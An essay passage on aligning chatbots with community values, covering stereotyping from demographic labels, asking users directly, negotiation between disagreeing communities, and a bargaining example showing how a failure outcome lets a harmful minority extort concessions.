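One reply is to define communities more narrowly, for example as young women in one city instead of a whole country. But smaller groups provide less data, and narrower labels still predict individuals' judgements poorly. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Tiancheng Hu and Nigel Collier in which characteristics such as age, sex and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks. Earlier studies cited by Wedgwood and colleagues found that models gave stereotyped reasons when they answered for a country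 and made members of a group seem more alike than they are.

A better reply is to let the person say which values and communities matter to her. The chatbot can ask the woman how her family makes such decisions and how she feels about that, instead of guessing from her nationality. This avoids much of the stereotyping. Asking her is less reliable if she is afraid of her family or has never been free to consider an alternative, so she also needs protections that don't depend on her asking for them.

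Steering by community doesn't settle a shared decision when two communities disagree about it. The woman's family might expect the couple to live with the suitor's parents, while his family expects them to live alone. Tzeng and Dignum suggest designing AI systems to model such disagreements and negotiate, much as residents, developers and campaigners might revise a city plan together. They add that agreement isn't guaranteed even within one community.

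The result of a negotiation depends heavily on what happens if it fails. A 2023 note on Arbital's page, signed with Yudkowsky's initials, credits Thomas Cederborg with showing how badly this can go. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed a kind of parliament in which representatives of different views bargain, and if they fail, one of them, chosen at random, decides everything. Suppose that 99% of people would use that power to create a world worth 1 to everyone else, while 1% would create one worth −100. The expected value of failure for ordinary people is then

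0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The other 99% would do better to accept a world worth nothing to them than to risk failure, so the 1% could demand almost everything in return for doing no harm.

Families also bargain from a starting point. If the woman's parents can marry her to the man without her agreement, she may have to give up a lot just to delay the wedding. If the law requires her consent, as Article 16 does, the wedding can't go ahead until they persuade her.
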